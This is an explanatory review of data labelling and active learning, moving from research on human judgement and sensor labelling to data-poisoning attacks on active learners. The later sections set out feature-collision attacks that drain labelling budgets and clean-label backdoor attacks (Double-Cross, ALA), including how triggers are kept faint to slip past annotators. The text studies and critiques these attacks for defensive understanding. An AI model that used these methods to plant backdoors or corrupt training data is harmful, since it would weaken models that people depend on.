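Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how well people understand interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. A login at 3 a.m. may be suspicious for an accountant but not for a night nurse, which is a two-way interaction. If the accountant's login is suspicious only when it also comes from abroad, the interaction is three-way. The researchers gave people bar graphs of interactions and asked them to complete descriptions of the graphs. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

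The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). At the four-way level they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves out some variables. An annotator who did this would still return a label, and the label would not show that the annotator had ignored some columns.

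The limit applies to variables that people must consider together, and the experimenters designed their problems so that nobody could consider the variables separately. Many labelling tasks let the annotator weigh the columns one at a time, but *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that people do that badly too. It draws on studies in which judges and formulas predicted the same outcome from the same information. In one, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois saw ten measures for each of 90 other students, such as test scores and peer ratings, and predicted those students' first-year grades.

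The simplest formula puts every measure on a common scale, sets the signs so that a higher number always indicates a better result, and adds the measures with equal weights. The table gives correlations between the predictions and actual outcomes, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

| Prediction | Average judge | Formula fitted to the judge's answers | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
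|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, although the judges' figure in the last row comes from only 23 students. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. The formula still relies on people for the choice of variables and their directions. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, notes that predicting happy marriages from rainfall in Nigeria would have been just as simple, but useless.

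Dawes also shows why adding cues works so well. Suppose there are M cues, with an average correlation of r with the outcome and c with one another. The correlation between their sum and the outcome is then:

M × r / √(M + M(M − 1) × c)

Adding ten weak cues with r = 0.25 and c = 0.1 gives 2.5 / √19, or about 0.57, because the errors in separate cues partly cancel out. Someone who kept only three of those cues in mind and added them perfectly would get 0.75 / √3.6, or about 0.40.

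In the second column of figures, a formula fitted to a judge's answers predicted the outcome better than the judge did. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the judge's policy more consistently than the judge does, but Dawes doubted that the policy explained the result, because formulas with random weights of the right signs predicted about as well. Either way, a model can be more accurate than the person who labelled its training data. A developer who tests it against more labels from the same person will then count some of its correct answers as mistakes.

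Larger reviews found a smaller gap. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than people on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners and reports "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods overall. These comparisons involve forecasts about people, which even the best formula often gets wrong, so they may overstate the trouble an annotator would have with a clear-cut category.

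These studies support Müller and Böttinger's remark better on accuracy than on speed. Halford's participants slowed down as the problems grew, but they were reading graphs and finishing sentences, and none of the studies timed annotators labelling rows of a table. Some numerical labels are also easy for people, such as marking a temperature above 38 degrees as a fever, but a one-line program can do that without an annotator.

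### Taking the label from an outcome or a measurement

If a simple formula beats the annotator, the annotator's labels may be worse than the model's own predictions. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, while using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the right answer for 80%. A developer who used the loan officers as the oracle would mislabel about a quarter of the training set, even though the correct labels are in the bankruptcy records.

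Outcomes take time to appear in records. The developer can wait three years, or train on firms from three years ago and hope that the economy has not changed too much. Outcomes also tend to be missing for part of the pool. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and Dawes makes the same point about universities, which see how students do later only if they admitted them. A model trained on those records learns little about the people who were turned away, and an annotator asked to guess what would have happened to them faces the original problem again.

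Active learning is still useful here if finding the answer costs money. The yeast robot described earlier selected experiments, and a model could select patients for an expensive blood test in the same way. The selection rule would stay the same, but a laboratory would supply the labels instead of an annotator.

People can also do only the part of the task they are good at. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes recounts, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features in each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died, and the severity ratings had practically no correlation with how long they survived, but a regression that combined the coded features did predict survival. With a pool like this, a developer would do better to ask specialists to code features than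 to rate severity.

The case also qualifies the claim that people are good with images. Few crowd workers could have coded those biopsies, and even the doctors, who could, failed when asked to make a forecast from them.

### Drawing the numbers

A photograph is a table of numbers displayed in a form people can use, so one remedy for slow labelling is to plot other numbers too. A cardiologist can spot an irregular heartbeat in a plotted trace without reading the voltages. A spectrogram turns sound into a picture, with time on the horizontal axis, pitch on the vertical axis and loudness shown as brightness. An annotator looking for bird calls can see a whole minute at once and play only the promising parts instead of listening to all of it.

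But a trace is only a wavy line to someone who has not learned to read it. Dawes gives the example of chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than other experts do but know which ones to look at. Such training lets people recognise what they would otherwise have to work out. It takes years, so the people who have it are expensive and have little time for labelling.

Scatterplots can show a whole pool in one picture. Software reduces each item's numbers to two coordinates, keeping similar items close together as far as possible, and then draws every item as a point. The annotator uses the plot, instead of the usual acquisition function, to choose which points to label next. Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018) tested four such displays in *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*. The most useful ones coloured the points by class or drew a boundary around each class.

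Bernard and colleagues report that people choosing points from a plot could outperform active learning, but only when the reduction to two dimensions separated the classes well. If it does not, the annotator sees a single cloud of points. The developer cannot easily check the separation beforehand, because doing so takes labels. The companion paper *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms* (Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues, 2018) describes how people pick their points. Some choose points where the regions of two classes meet, which amounts to uncertainty sampling by eye.

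All this helps more with choosing items than with labelling them. A dot's position may hint at its class, but an annotator who sees only the dot has little other evidence, and a confident guess from the plot would mostly repeat the model's existing prediction.

Pictures also help little when a label depends on a sum. Dawes includes a 1961 experiment in which people saw ellipses that varied in size, elongation and greyness. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying these three quantities in pairs and adding the products. Participants estimated the value and then learned the right answer after every trial. Their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, far better than the judges in the other studies managed. Adding the three quantities with equal weights did better still, with a correlation of 0.97, even though the true formula used products.

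### Labelling sensor data from video and diaries

A wrist sensor that measures acceleration in three directions 50 times a second produces 9,000 numbers a minute. A plot of them shows when the wearer is walking, but brushing teeth and stirring a pot may look much the same. A common solution is to film the wearer as well. The annotator labels the video, and the system copies each label to the sensor readings from the same moment. The model's only input is the sensor readings, so it can later work without a camera.

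This makes the numbers only as easy to label as video. At the rates Yoshida and colleagues measured, marking the start and end of every action in an hour of recording would take between two and four and a half hours. The two clocks also have to agree. If the camera's clock is five seconds behind, the label "sitting" will be attached to readings from somebody who is still walking to the chair.

The labelling work soon becomes too much for people. Wang, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised decoding of long-term, naturalistic human neural recordings*, had at least a week of continuous recordings from each of six epilepsy patients, with about 100 electrodes on the surface of the brain. They used software to measure movement in the video and speech in the audio, while another program sorted two-second stretches of brain activity into clusters. The system then named each cluster "movement",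 "speech" or "rest" according to what was happening at the time. Two people labelled about 3% of each day's video and audio by hand as a check.

The movement detector agreed with the hand labels 74% of the time, and the speech detector 75%. The final labels on the brain recordings were correct 54% to 70% of the time, depending on the patient and the category. That was better than chance on most days, but a developer would want cleaner labels for training. Some errors occurred because the software could not tell a patient's movements from those of a nurse who was also on camera.

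Many people will not accept a camera at home, so researchers have to rely on diaries for them. *When the Ground Truth is not True* (Yamagata, Tonkin and colleagues, 2023) examined about 100 days of diary entries from people whose homes contained sensors. Participants tended to record their showers and baths on the hour or half-hour, and often rounded other times to the nearest five minutes. Annotators marking events in a video are usually off by a fraction of a second, so the diary errors are hundreds of times larger.

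Yamagata and colleagues estimate how each person rounds times in a diary, then turn each entry into a probability that the activity was happening at a given moment. If someone who rounds to the half-hour records a shower from 8:00 to 8:30, it could have started anywhere from 7:45 to 8:15 and ended anywhere from 8:15 to 8:45. By 8:05, 20 of the 30 possible minutes for the start have passed and the shower cannot have ended, so the label is 20/30, or 0.67. In simulations, these labels had a lower mean squared error than yes-or-no labels. Yes-or-no labels had a better F1 score, which combines precision and recall, unless the diary times were also consistently early or late.

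Such a correction cannot restore an event that a participant never recorded in the diary. Yamagata and colleagues cite a six-week study of smartphone use in which participants reported at most 70% of the events that the phone had detected.

### Security logs and the AI² system

Computer security logs have most of these problems. A log is a long list of numbers and codes, the signs of an attack may lie in how several of them combine, and there is no video to watch alongside. In *AI2*, Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues (2016) built a system that uses human labels despite these problems. They tested it on 3.6 billion log lines generated by millions of users over three months. At about 40 million lines a day, someone reading one line a second without stopping would need more than a year to read one day's log.

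With AI², analysts do not have to read the raw log lines. The system computes summary quantities from them, then uses methods that need no labels to find events that look unusual. According to AAU, an association of research universities, analysts confirm which of these events are real attacks, and the system feeds their answers into its models for the next set of data. The loop runs daily. The analysts answer a yes-or-no question about one event, and they can investigate it using information outside the log, such as whether an employee is travelling.

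When the analysts checked 200 events a day, the system caught more than 86% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.4% of harmless events. Outlier detection without the analysts' answers caught only 73.7% of attacks even when it could flag 1,000 events a day, and it wrongly flagged more than 22% of harmless events. Veeramachaneni and colleagues report that, over the whole test, the detection rate was on average 3.41 times as high as with outlier detection alone. Most unusual events are harmless, and the system learned from the analysts' labels which kinds not to flag.

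That comparison is between having labels and having none, so it does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the events well. Labels for 200 events picked in some other way might also have improved the system a good deal. Because analysts see only the chosen events, an attack that looks ordinary on every quantity the system computes may never reach them, and the model would then get no label for it. An intruder who can generate plenty of strange but harmless events could also use up the day's 200 places with them.

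## Attacks that fill the labelling queue and lower accuracy

To make an active learner less accurate by adding items to its pool, an attacker must get the system to select them, and training on them must leave the model worse than it would otherwise have been. These conditions are hard to meet together when annotators are honest, because uncertainty sampling selects items on which the model is unsure, and a correct label for such an item usually improves the model. The attacker therefore needs items that look informative but contribute nothing useful to training.

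An attacker who just wants to use up the labelling budget needs to meet only the first condition. The intruder who floods AI² with strange but harmless events is an example.

### Adding and deleting items

*Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to interfere with selection in fields such as spam filtering and intrusion detection. The attacker can put items into the pool (an adding attack) or take them out (a deleting attack). In experiments with naive Bayes, a simple classifier often used in spam filters, both attacks made an active learner select less efficiently.

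In the earlier threshold example, an attacker can do damage by deleting items, without crafting any. The true threshold is 0.637, and the pool holds about a thousand points between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker removes the hundred or so points between 0.6 and 0.7. The system can still narrow the threshold to that gap, but it has no points left to query there. If it guesses the middle of the gap, it may be wrong by up to 0.05, however many labels the developer buys. Few outsiders can delete items from a developer's pool, but a spammer could get a similar effect by holding back the messages that would improve the filter most.

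Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) examined weaknesses throughout the active learning loop in *Adversarial Active Learning*. They argue that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep changing their methods and every change calls for new labels. The attackers also supply much of the data. Some of the weaknesses they discuss come from assumptions peculiar to active learning, while others affect machine learning in general but get worse when the model chooses its own training data.

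Their paper included a small demonstration, which David Miller, Hu and colleagues later examined in *Adversarial Learning* (2017). The data had two features and two overlapping classes, which the model divided with a straight line. In each round, the attacker added one item close to the current line, where uncertainty sampling would select it, and chose the item whose label would lower accuracy the most. This required knowing the selection rule, the position of the line after every round and even the true distribution of the data, which developers never know. David Miller and colleagues call that last assumption wholly unrealistic. They also infer that the attack relied on the oracle mislabelling some of the items, although their experiments showed that an attacker can do harm without any mislabelling. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, likewise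 describes the 2014 attack as working if the oracle's labels for these items are somewhat noisy.

### Sending many photographs to one point

Müller and Böttinger found an attack that exploits transfer learning, a common way of coping with a small labelling budget. The attack needs neither wrong labels nor knowledge of the model's decision boundary. In transfer learning, the developer downloads a large network that somebody else has trained and uses it as a feature extractor, which turns each photograph or recording into a list of numbers describing its content. The developer then trains only a small classifier on those numbers. Aggarwal, Popescu and Hudelot (2022), in *Optimizing Active Learning for Low Annotation Budgets*, recommend this design for active learning when labels are scarce.

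Müller and Böttinger extracted features from images with ResNet-50, a public network with more than 25 million weights, and from sounds with YAMNet, a public audio network. They froze the weights of both networks during training and put a classifier of one or two layers on top.

The attacker knows the extractor but not the classifier or the acquisition function. They can add a small number of unlabelled items to the pool but cannot change any labels. Knowing the extractor is a modest requirement, since many developers use the same few public networks. It gives the attacker a lot of control because the classifier receives only the extracted features, so it cannot distinguish two photographs that produce the same ones.

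The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph x and looks for a small alteration δ that minimises this quantity:

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖

Here f is the feature extractor, μ is a list of features chosen by the attacker, and the double bars denote length. The first term is the distance between the altered photograph's features and μ. The second is the size of the alteration, weighted by β. The attacker repeats the search on photographs of dogs, ships, horses and so on, always with the same μ. The altered photographs still look like dogs, ships and horses to a person, but their features all end up close to μ.

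Attacks of this type, called feature collisions, usually aim to make the model misclassify a single test image. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, explains that the attacker alters training images from one class so that their features approach those of the test image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues did this to a classifier of dogs and fish with a frozen feature extractor in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. Müller and Böttinger lowered overall accuracy by moving the features of images from every class to the same point.

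The attack sets μ to a list of zeros, which worked better than the other points tested, including a list of ones and the average of the features. With zeros, the search converged more easily, and because ordinary photographs almost never have features that are all zero, the classifier was unsure about the crafted items from the start. Results improved further when the attacker started with photographs whose features were already fairly close to zero, which left less to alter, and used the same number from each class.

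The search does not bring the features exactly to zero. For STL, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes, the average loss fell from about 66,451 to 108. The size penalty can have had little effect on this result. With β at 0.00001 for images, changing every colour value in an STL photograph by five levels would add less than 0.01 to the total, by the printed formula. The published examples look almost the same as the originals, probably more because the search starts from the original photograph and stops after 500 steps than because of the penalty.

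### Why the queue stays full

An attacker could craft 500 items, 50 from each of ten classes, so that the classifier receives almost the same features for all of them. The classifier then has to give them almost the same prediction, and at most 50 of the predictions can be right. The prediction that best fits the labels gives each class a probability of 10%. Its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible with ten classes.

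Labelling an ordinary photograph of a dog lowers the scores of similar photographs. But with crafted items, the annotator labels one "dog", the next one at the same point "ship", and the one after that "horse". The labels are all correct, but the classifier learns from them that an item at that point could belong to any class. The scores of the remaining crafted items therefore stay high, and the system keeps selecting them. The unlearnable questions about photographs described earlier stayed in the queue in much the same way, although nobody had planted them.

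Setting every feature to zero adds to this effect in a one-layer classifier. Such a classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant for that class. If all the features are zero, only the constants remain. If the constants are roughly equal, the predicted probabilities are too, and the entropy is close to its maximum. In a two-layer classifier, the first layer also has constants, which feed into the second, so the prediction at zero can be further from an even split. This may be why the system selected somewhat fewer crafted items in the two-layer runs.

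### The results and the over-selection ratio

Müller and Böttinger tested the attack on STL, on the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10 and on recordings of ten spoken commands. In each test, the classifier started with 20 clean labelled items and then selected 500 more by entropy from a pool containing 500 crafted items. They measured accuracy on separate, unaltered test items.

The over-selection ratio is the share of crafted items that the system selected, divided by the share that random selection would have selected. In the first row of the table, the system selected all the crafted items and random selection would have selected 12.6% of them, so the ratio is 1 / 0.126, or about 8.

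| Data | Layers | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Crafted items selected, of 500 | Over-selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 500 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 500 | 77 |
| Audio | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 500 | 63 |
| STL | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 430 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 416 | 64 |
| Audio | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 499 | 62 |

The attack meets the first condition. In the three one-layer runs, the system used its entire labelling budget on crafted items. Across all six runs, it selected 94.8% of the crafted items on average.

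The ratios depend on the size of the pool as well as on the attack. A ratio reaches its maximum, roughly the size of the pool divided by the number of labels, once the system has selected every crafted item. The ratio is 77 for the attack on CIFAR-10 and 8 for the one on STL because the CIFAR-10 pool was about ten times as large. The STL figure may be slightly low. Müller and Böttinger say that clean items outnumbered crafted ones by eight to one, which would make the crafted items a ninth of the pool. Random selection of 500 items would then take 11.1% of the crafted items, and the ratio would be 9.

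The loss of accuracy varies much more than the selection rate does. The fall of 51.5 percentage points in the first row is by far the largest of the six, and the average is 19. A second layer reduced the fall on STL to 14.4 points. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the success of backdoor and targeted attacks varied similarly, depending heavily on the training procedure, the model and the dataset.

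The models for two of the three datasets were also weak before the attack. The audio classifiers got about a quarter of the commands right, when guessing among ten would get a tenth right. No developer would deploy such a model, so its fall to 14% is weak evidence of what the attack would do to a working speech system. The CIFAR-10 classifiers reached only 43%, whereas Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, reached 93% with a frozen ResNet-50, using 50,000 labels and enlarging the pictures before extracting features. STL is the only one of the three datasets where the attack spoiled a model that worked well.

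### Lost labels or a damaged model

It is less clear that the attack meets the second condition. Müller and Böttinger write that the crafted items will break any classifier trained on the extracted features, because items with identical features have different labels. But ordinary photographs do not have features close to zero, and contradictory labels at one point need not make predictions elsewhere less accurate.

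Mathematically, items whose features are all zero should have little effect on a one-layer classifier. When the classifier learns from an item, each weight changes in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so if all the features are zero, none of the weights change. The item affects only the constants, and a balanced set of labels pushes those towards equality. A classifier trained on 20 ordinary photographs and 500 items exactly at zero would therefore use the features in much the same way as one trained on the 20 photographs alone.

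On this reading, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 34.7% mostly because the system had 20 useful labels instead of 520. The two-layer result on STL is consistent with this. The system selected 430 crafted items and 70 ordinary ones, which with the first 20 gave it 90 useful labels, and accuracy fell only to 70.0%. A run that stopped after the first 20 labels would show how much of the fall comes from lost labels, but the published results do not include one.

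The crafted items may also have done some direct damage. Their features are close to zero but not exactly zero, so they move the weights a little, and they outnumber the 20 useful items by 25 to 1. Müller and Böttinger also stopped training early to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training items instead of learning a general pattern. With so many contradictory items in the training set, training may have stopped before the classifier had learned much from the 20 useful ones.

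Lu and colleagues provide better evidence that crafted items can damage a classifier on a frozen extractor. They did not use active learning, and they kept all 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images in the training set, so lost labels cannot explain their results. Their attacker is also much better informed, and knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker picks weights for the final layer that would make it perform badly.
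2. The attacker calculates a set of features that would cancel the pull of the clean data, so that training settles on the bad weights.
3. The attacker alters ordinary images until their features come close to the calculated ones, using an objective much like Müller and Böttinger's.

Adding 1,500 crafted images, or 3% of the clean training set, lowered accuracy from 93.03% to 71.50%. But 181 of those images had abnormally large pixel values, and when Lu and colleagues removed them, accuracy recovered to 85.82%. About two thirds of the damage therefore depended on an eighth of the images, which a simple check could catch. A version of the attack with a weaker limit on visible change lowered accuracy to 59.58%, but after the same check it was no more effective than the first version, with accuracy at 86.38%. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to find normal-looking images that produce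 the features an attacker wants.

If the attack only wasted labels, the developer can recover by buying more once the crafted items have run out. If training on those items damaged the model, the developer has to find and remove them, or outweigh them with a lot of good data.

### What the lost labels cost

Müller and Böttinger list wasted annotator time among the effects of their attack, which would be a harm even if the model's accuracy never fell. The harm grows with the price of a label. Three crowd workers who each spend 1.7 seconds on a photograph, the self-paced rate given earlier, would label 500 crafted photographs in about 43 minutes of paid work. A specialist who needs ten minutes for each item would lose 83 hours to label 500 items.

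The attacker's costs do not rise with the annotator's wages. Müller and Böttinger needed 73 to 113 seconds to craft each item on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, so 500 items take 10 to 16 hours of unattended computing. This is a poor use of computing time against crowd workers, who label the photographs far faster than the attacker can make them, but a very good one against radiologists or malware analysts, whose wages are higher.

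In Miller's 2015 malware study, described earlier, experts reviewed 80 files a day and detection reached 89%. If an attacker filled 70 of those reviews with files that taught the detector nothing, and the other ten were as useful as before, detection would fall to about 77%, even though the analysts would be just as busy and make no mistakes. Even a short delay in detection helps a malware author. Miller cites a study in which antivirus products caught 66% of malware within a day of its appearance, 72% within a week and 93% within a month, so many files can do harm before anybody recognises them.

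To keep the queue full, the attacker needs roughly one crafted item for each label to be wasted, and the crafted items' share of the pool matters much less. Suppose a pool holds 40,000 clean items and 500 crafted ones, and the developer can pay for 500 labels. Random selection would use about six labels on crafted items, while a system that always ranks them first would use all 500. Doubling the number of clean items would halve the number of wasted labels under random selection but would not change it under the other system.

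An attacker could feasibly get 500 items into a pool when developers collect data from the web. Carlini and co-authors, whose work *SAGE* (2026) reviews, showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying expired domains that these collections still linked to. For LAION-400M, the smaller collection, that is about 40,000 images. However, a developer who drew 40,000 images from it at random would get only about four of the attacker's, so the attacker would do better to buy domains with images of the subject the developer is likely to search for.

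### Retraining the feature extractor

Müller and Böttinger also report that unfreezing the extractor and training it together with the classifier completely removed the effect of the attack. The extractor then receives hundreds of altered photographs with correct labels and learns to give the dogs different features from the ships despite the alterations, so the crafted items stop colliding. Developers sometimes deliberately train models on altered examples to make them more robust, and the attacker's items have the same effect here.

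They do not consider retraining the whole network a satisfactory defence. With ResNet-50, the developer would be adjusting more than 25 million weights using about 500 labels, or some 50,000 weights per label, and the network could easily memorise those items. Training the whole network also takes far more computing than training one or two layers. The main difficulty is that the extractor can be retrained only once the developer has plenty of labels, and the attack uses up the labelling budget at the start. Until the extractor is retrained, the attacker can keep adding items.

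Retraining shows that the annotators' work need not be permanently lost. Their labels correctly describe the photographs, and only the frozen extractor makes them useless. The attacker designed the collision for one network, so switching to a different public one might separate the items without retraining, but Müller and Böttinger did not test this.

### Conditions the experiments did not test

In these experiments, a program instead of a person gave each crafted item the label of the photograph or recording it came from. This is equivalent to having an annotator who always answers, never makes a mistake and never reports anything odd. A real annotator who noticed something strange about the first fifty items might stop labelling and ask where they came from.

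In the threat model, the attacker does not know the acquisition function, but all six runs used entropy. Margin and least confidence would probably behave similarly, since a prediction split evenly between the classes scores highly on all three. A diversity method such as CoreSet should behave quite differently, because it picks the items farthest from anything already labelled. Once the annotator has labelled one crafted item, all the others are very close to it, so CoreSet would be unlikely to select a second. The attack may therefore depend more on uncertainty sampling than the threat model implies.

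Müller and Böttinger's attack depends on the attacker guessing the extractor correctly, but the attacker doesn't also have to match the classifier, because the collision happens before the classifier is involved. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, instead tuned images to make one particular model uncertain. Models with a different design, or with different random starting weights, selected those images about as often as random selection would.

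Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the feature-collision attack on an active learner. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) proposes finding harmful training items by checking their labels against the trained model, but its experiments cover false labels and another kind of crafted item, not feature collisions. *Recovering from Poisoning through Active Learning (RPAL) Framework* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) provides code for studying accuracy-lowering attacks on Android malware detectors that use active learning. As the framework's name suggests, active learning might also help a model recover, if it selects items for labelling where bad training data have left the model unsure.

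## Attacks that plant a hidden trigger through correct labels

Developers test for accuracy, so they usually notice a large fall in it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still answers ordinary inputs correctly. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) gives the example of a model that blocks racist adverts. An attacker uploads harmless adverts that all carry the same faint pattern. The system selects some of them for labelling, and annotators correctly mark them as acceptable. Retraining teaches the model to associate the pattern with acceptable adverts. The attacker then adds the pattern to a racist advert, and the model lets it through.

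For this attack to work, the system must select the crafted adverts, and the adverts must share a pattern that the model will learn to rely on. They must also look unremarkable, or an annotator may hesitate or raise the alarm.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A black square in the corner of every cat photograph is easy to learn, but the model will probably still recognise the cats confidently, so uncertainty sampling will skip the photographs. Heavy noise would make the model unsure, but annotators would see it. The attacker could compute a different faint alteration for each photograph, as Müller and Böttinger did, but the photographs would then share no pattern to serve as a trigger.

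Zhi and colleagues wrongly present their own attack of this kind, ALA, as the first framework to target the acquisition function with poisoning. Double-Cross, which shapes its trigger to pass margin sampling, appeared at a security conference in August 2021, four years before ALA. Müller and Böttinger's attack on entropy sampling appeared in January 2021, and Brad Miller and colleagues demonstrated a simple attack on selection in 2014. The ALA paper cites none of the three. Its useful contribution is a direct comparison with random selection under three acquisition functions.

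### Getting crafted items selected

Double-Cross targets a model already in use that the developer keeps retraining on new data. The system sends each incoming image to an annotator if the model's top two probabilities differ by less than 0.3. The attacker does not know the model's design or parameters, but can submit images and see how the model classifies them. A second neural network, the generator, produces the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to images of the target class, the class the backdoor should later make the model predict, and uses the model's responses to improve the generator.

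In the grey-box version, the attacker sees confidence scores and knows the acquisition function, so the generator's training objective can penalise large margins directly. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the model's answer and does not know how the system selects images. The objective therefore penalises every correct answer, on the assumption that a model which gets an image wrong is probably also unsure about it. This is a rough substitute for the margin, because a model can be confidently wrong about an image, and margin sampling would then skip it.

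ALA assumes a white-box attacker with a full copy of the current model. The attacker ranks new images by entropy and labels the top ones by hand until enough of them belong to the target class. The attacker then searches through small changes to each image, such as noise, blur or different brightness, and keeps the version with the highest entropy once the trigger is on it. Unlike Double-Cross, which adapts the trigger to the model, ALA takes an existing trigger and adapts the image underneath. Its more successful trigger, SIG, is a pattern of regular stripes over the whole image.

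Zhi and colleagues tested ALA on a model that had already learned CIFAR-10. They built the pool by distorting each test image until the model got it wrong, and the system labelled 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds. Crafted items made up 0.5% of the pool. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the pool held about 50 crafted items, and the system labelled 1,000 items in total. The table gives averages over all ten target classes with the SIG trigger.

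| Acquisition function | Crafted items selected, before the search | Crafted items selected, after the search | Attack success rate, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |

Entropy sampling selected 89.4% of the crafted items and random selection 8.6%, an over-selection ratio of about 10. Margin sampling was much harder to exploit, probably because the search had maximised entropy. If the model gives one class 40% and six others 10% each, the entropy is 1.75 nats, but the margin between the top two classes is a fairly wide 0.30. An even split between two classes has a lower entropy of 0.69 nats and a margin of zero. Entropy sampling ranks the first image higher and margin sampling the second, so an attacker who optimises for the wrong rule loses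 much of the benefit.

The attacker also has little time. Under entropy sampling, the system selected nearly all of those crafted items in the first round and almost none later. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first retraining moves the model's decision boundaries, so the retrained model is less uncertain about items tuned to the old one.

### Getting past the annotator

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues limit the overall size of the trigger, and their training objective penalizes a visible trigger more heavily than an unselected image. This is because the attacker can send another image if the system skips one, but an annotator who notices a single trigger may expose the whole attack. The objective averages the selection penalties over a batch of images but adds up the visibility penalties, so a single conspicuous trigger counts in full.

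The annotator sees only the images sent for labelling, so the attacker can keep the trigger faint in those images and make it brighter when using the backdoor. Brightening the trigger raised the success rate without making the training images any more suspicious.

In June 2020, the researchers tried their images on real annotators through Amazon SageMaker, a service that selects images by active learning and sends them to paid workers. They attacked their own model, so no other customer was at risk. SageMaker's default rule selected any image with a margin below 0.5, a looser threshold than the 0.3 in their simulations, and it selected every triggered image.

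The workers labelled 1,000 images, 500 in a grey-box set and 500 in a black-box set. Each set had 100 images from each of five classes (motorhomes, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls). In the first three classes, 35 of the 100 images carried a trigger. Three workers labelled each image by choosing one of the five classes or "unsure", and collecting all 3,000 labels took less than an hour.

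Of the 210 triggered images, 206 (98.1%) received the label the attacker wanted. The other four were labelled "unsure", so none received a wrong class. All four were crayfish, and three came from the black-box set. The clean images received the correct label 99.1% of the time.

The attacker wanted the correct label, so accurate annotators help the attack. Paying three people to label each image reduces ordinary mistakes but doesn't protect against it, because all three will correctly answer "Rottweiler".

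The workers' task was easy, though, because a motorhome is hard to confuse with an owl. Faint noise might cause more hesitation if they had to tell a Rottweiler from a similar breed. SageMaker's guidelines did not mention malicious images, so the researchers did not warn the workers, which is realistic. The form also gave the workers no way to report an odd-looking image. The result therefore shows that the trigger did not change their labels, but some of them may have seen it, because zooming in reveals it. The researchers relied on their earlier simulations with the same images for the final step, in which the model learns the backdoor.

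ALA has had no such test. Zhi and colleagues describe the stripes as invisible to people, but a program supplied their labels. The stripes have an amplitude of 50 on a brightness scale that runs to 255, so this description is hard to accept without evidence. By the figures above, about 45 of the first 100 images sent for labelling would be crafted, all of the same class and with the same stripes. Even an annotator who would ignore the stripes on one ship might well question them after seeing so many.

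### Getting the model to learn the trigger

In the Double-Cross attack, every crafted image carries the same trigger pattern and receives the same label, so the model learns to associate the two. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using 12 target classes. After retraining, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of test images with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary images was unchanged.

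The triggered images made up less than 0.1% of the training set, but the attack is harder than that figure suggests because every crafted image must show the target class. When the number of triggered images was not limited, the researchers counted 778 among 1.2 million, equal to about 60% of an average ImageNet class of about 1,280 photographs. An attacker whose target class is Rottweilers therefore has to find several hundred photographs of Rottweilers.

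The attacker can spread the triggered images over more than one round. With Rottweilers as the target, sending 256 triggered images in each of two rounds worked better than sending 512 in one round. A cap on how many images each contributor can submit per round would therefore slow the attack but might not stop it.

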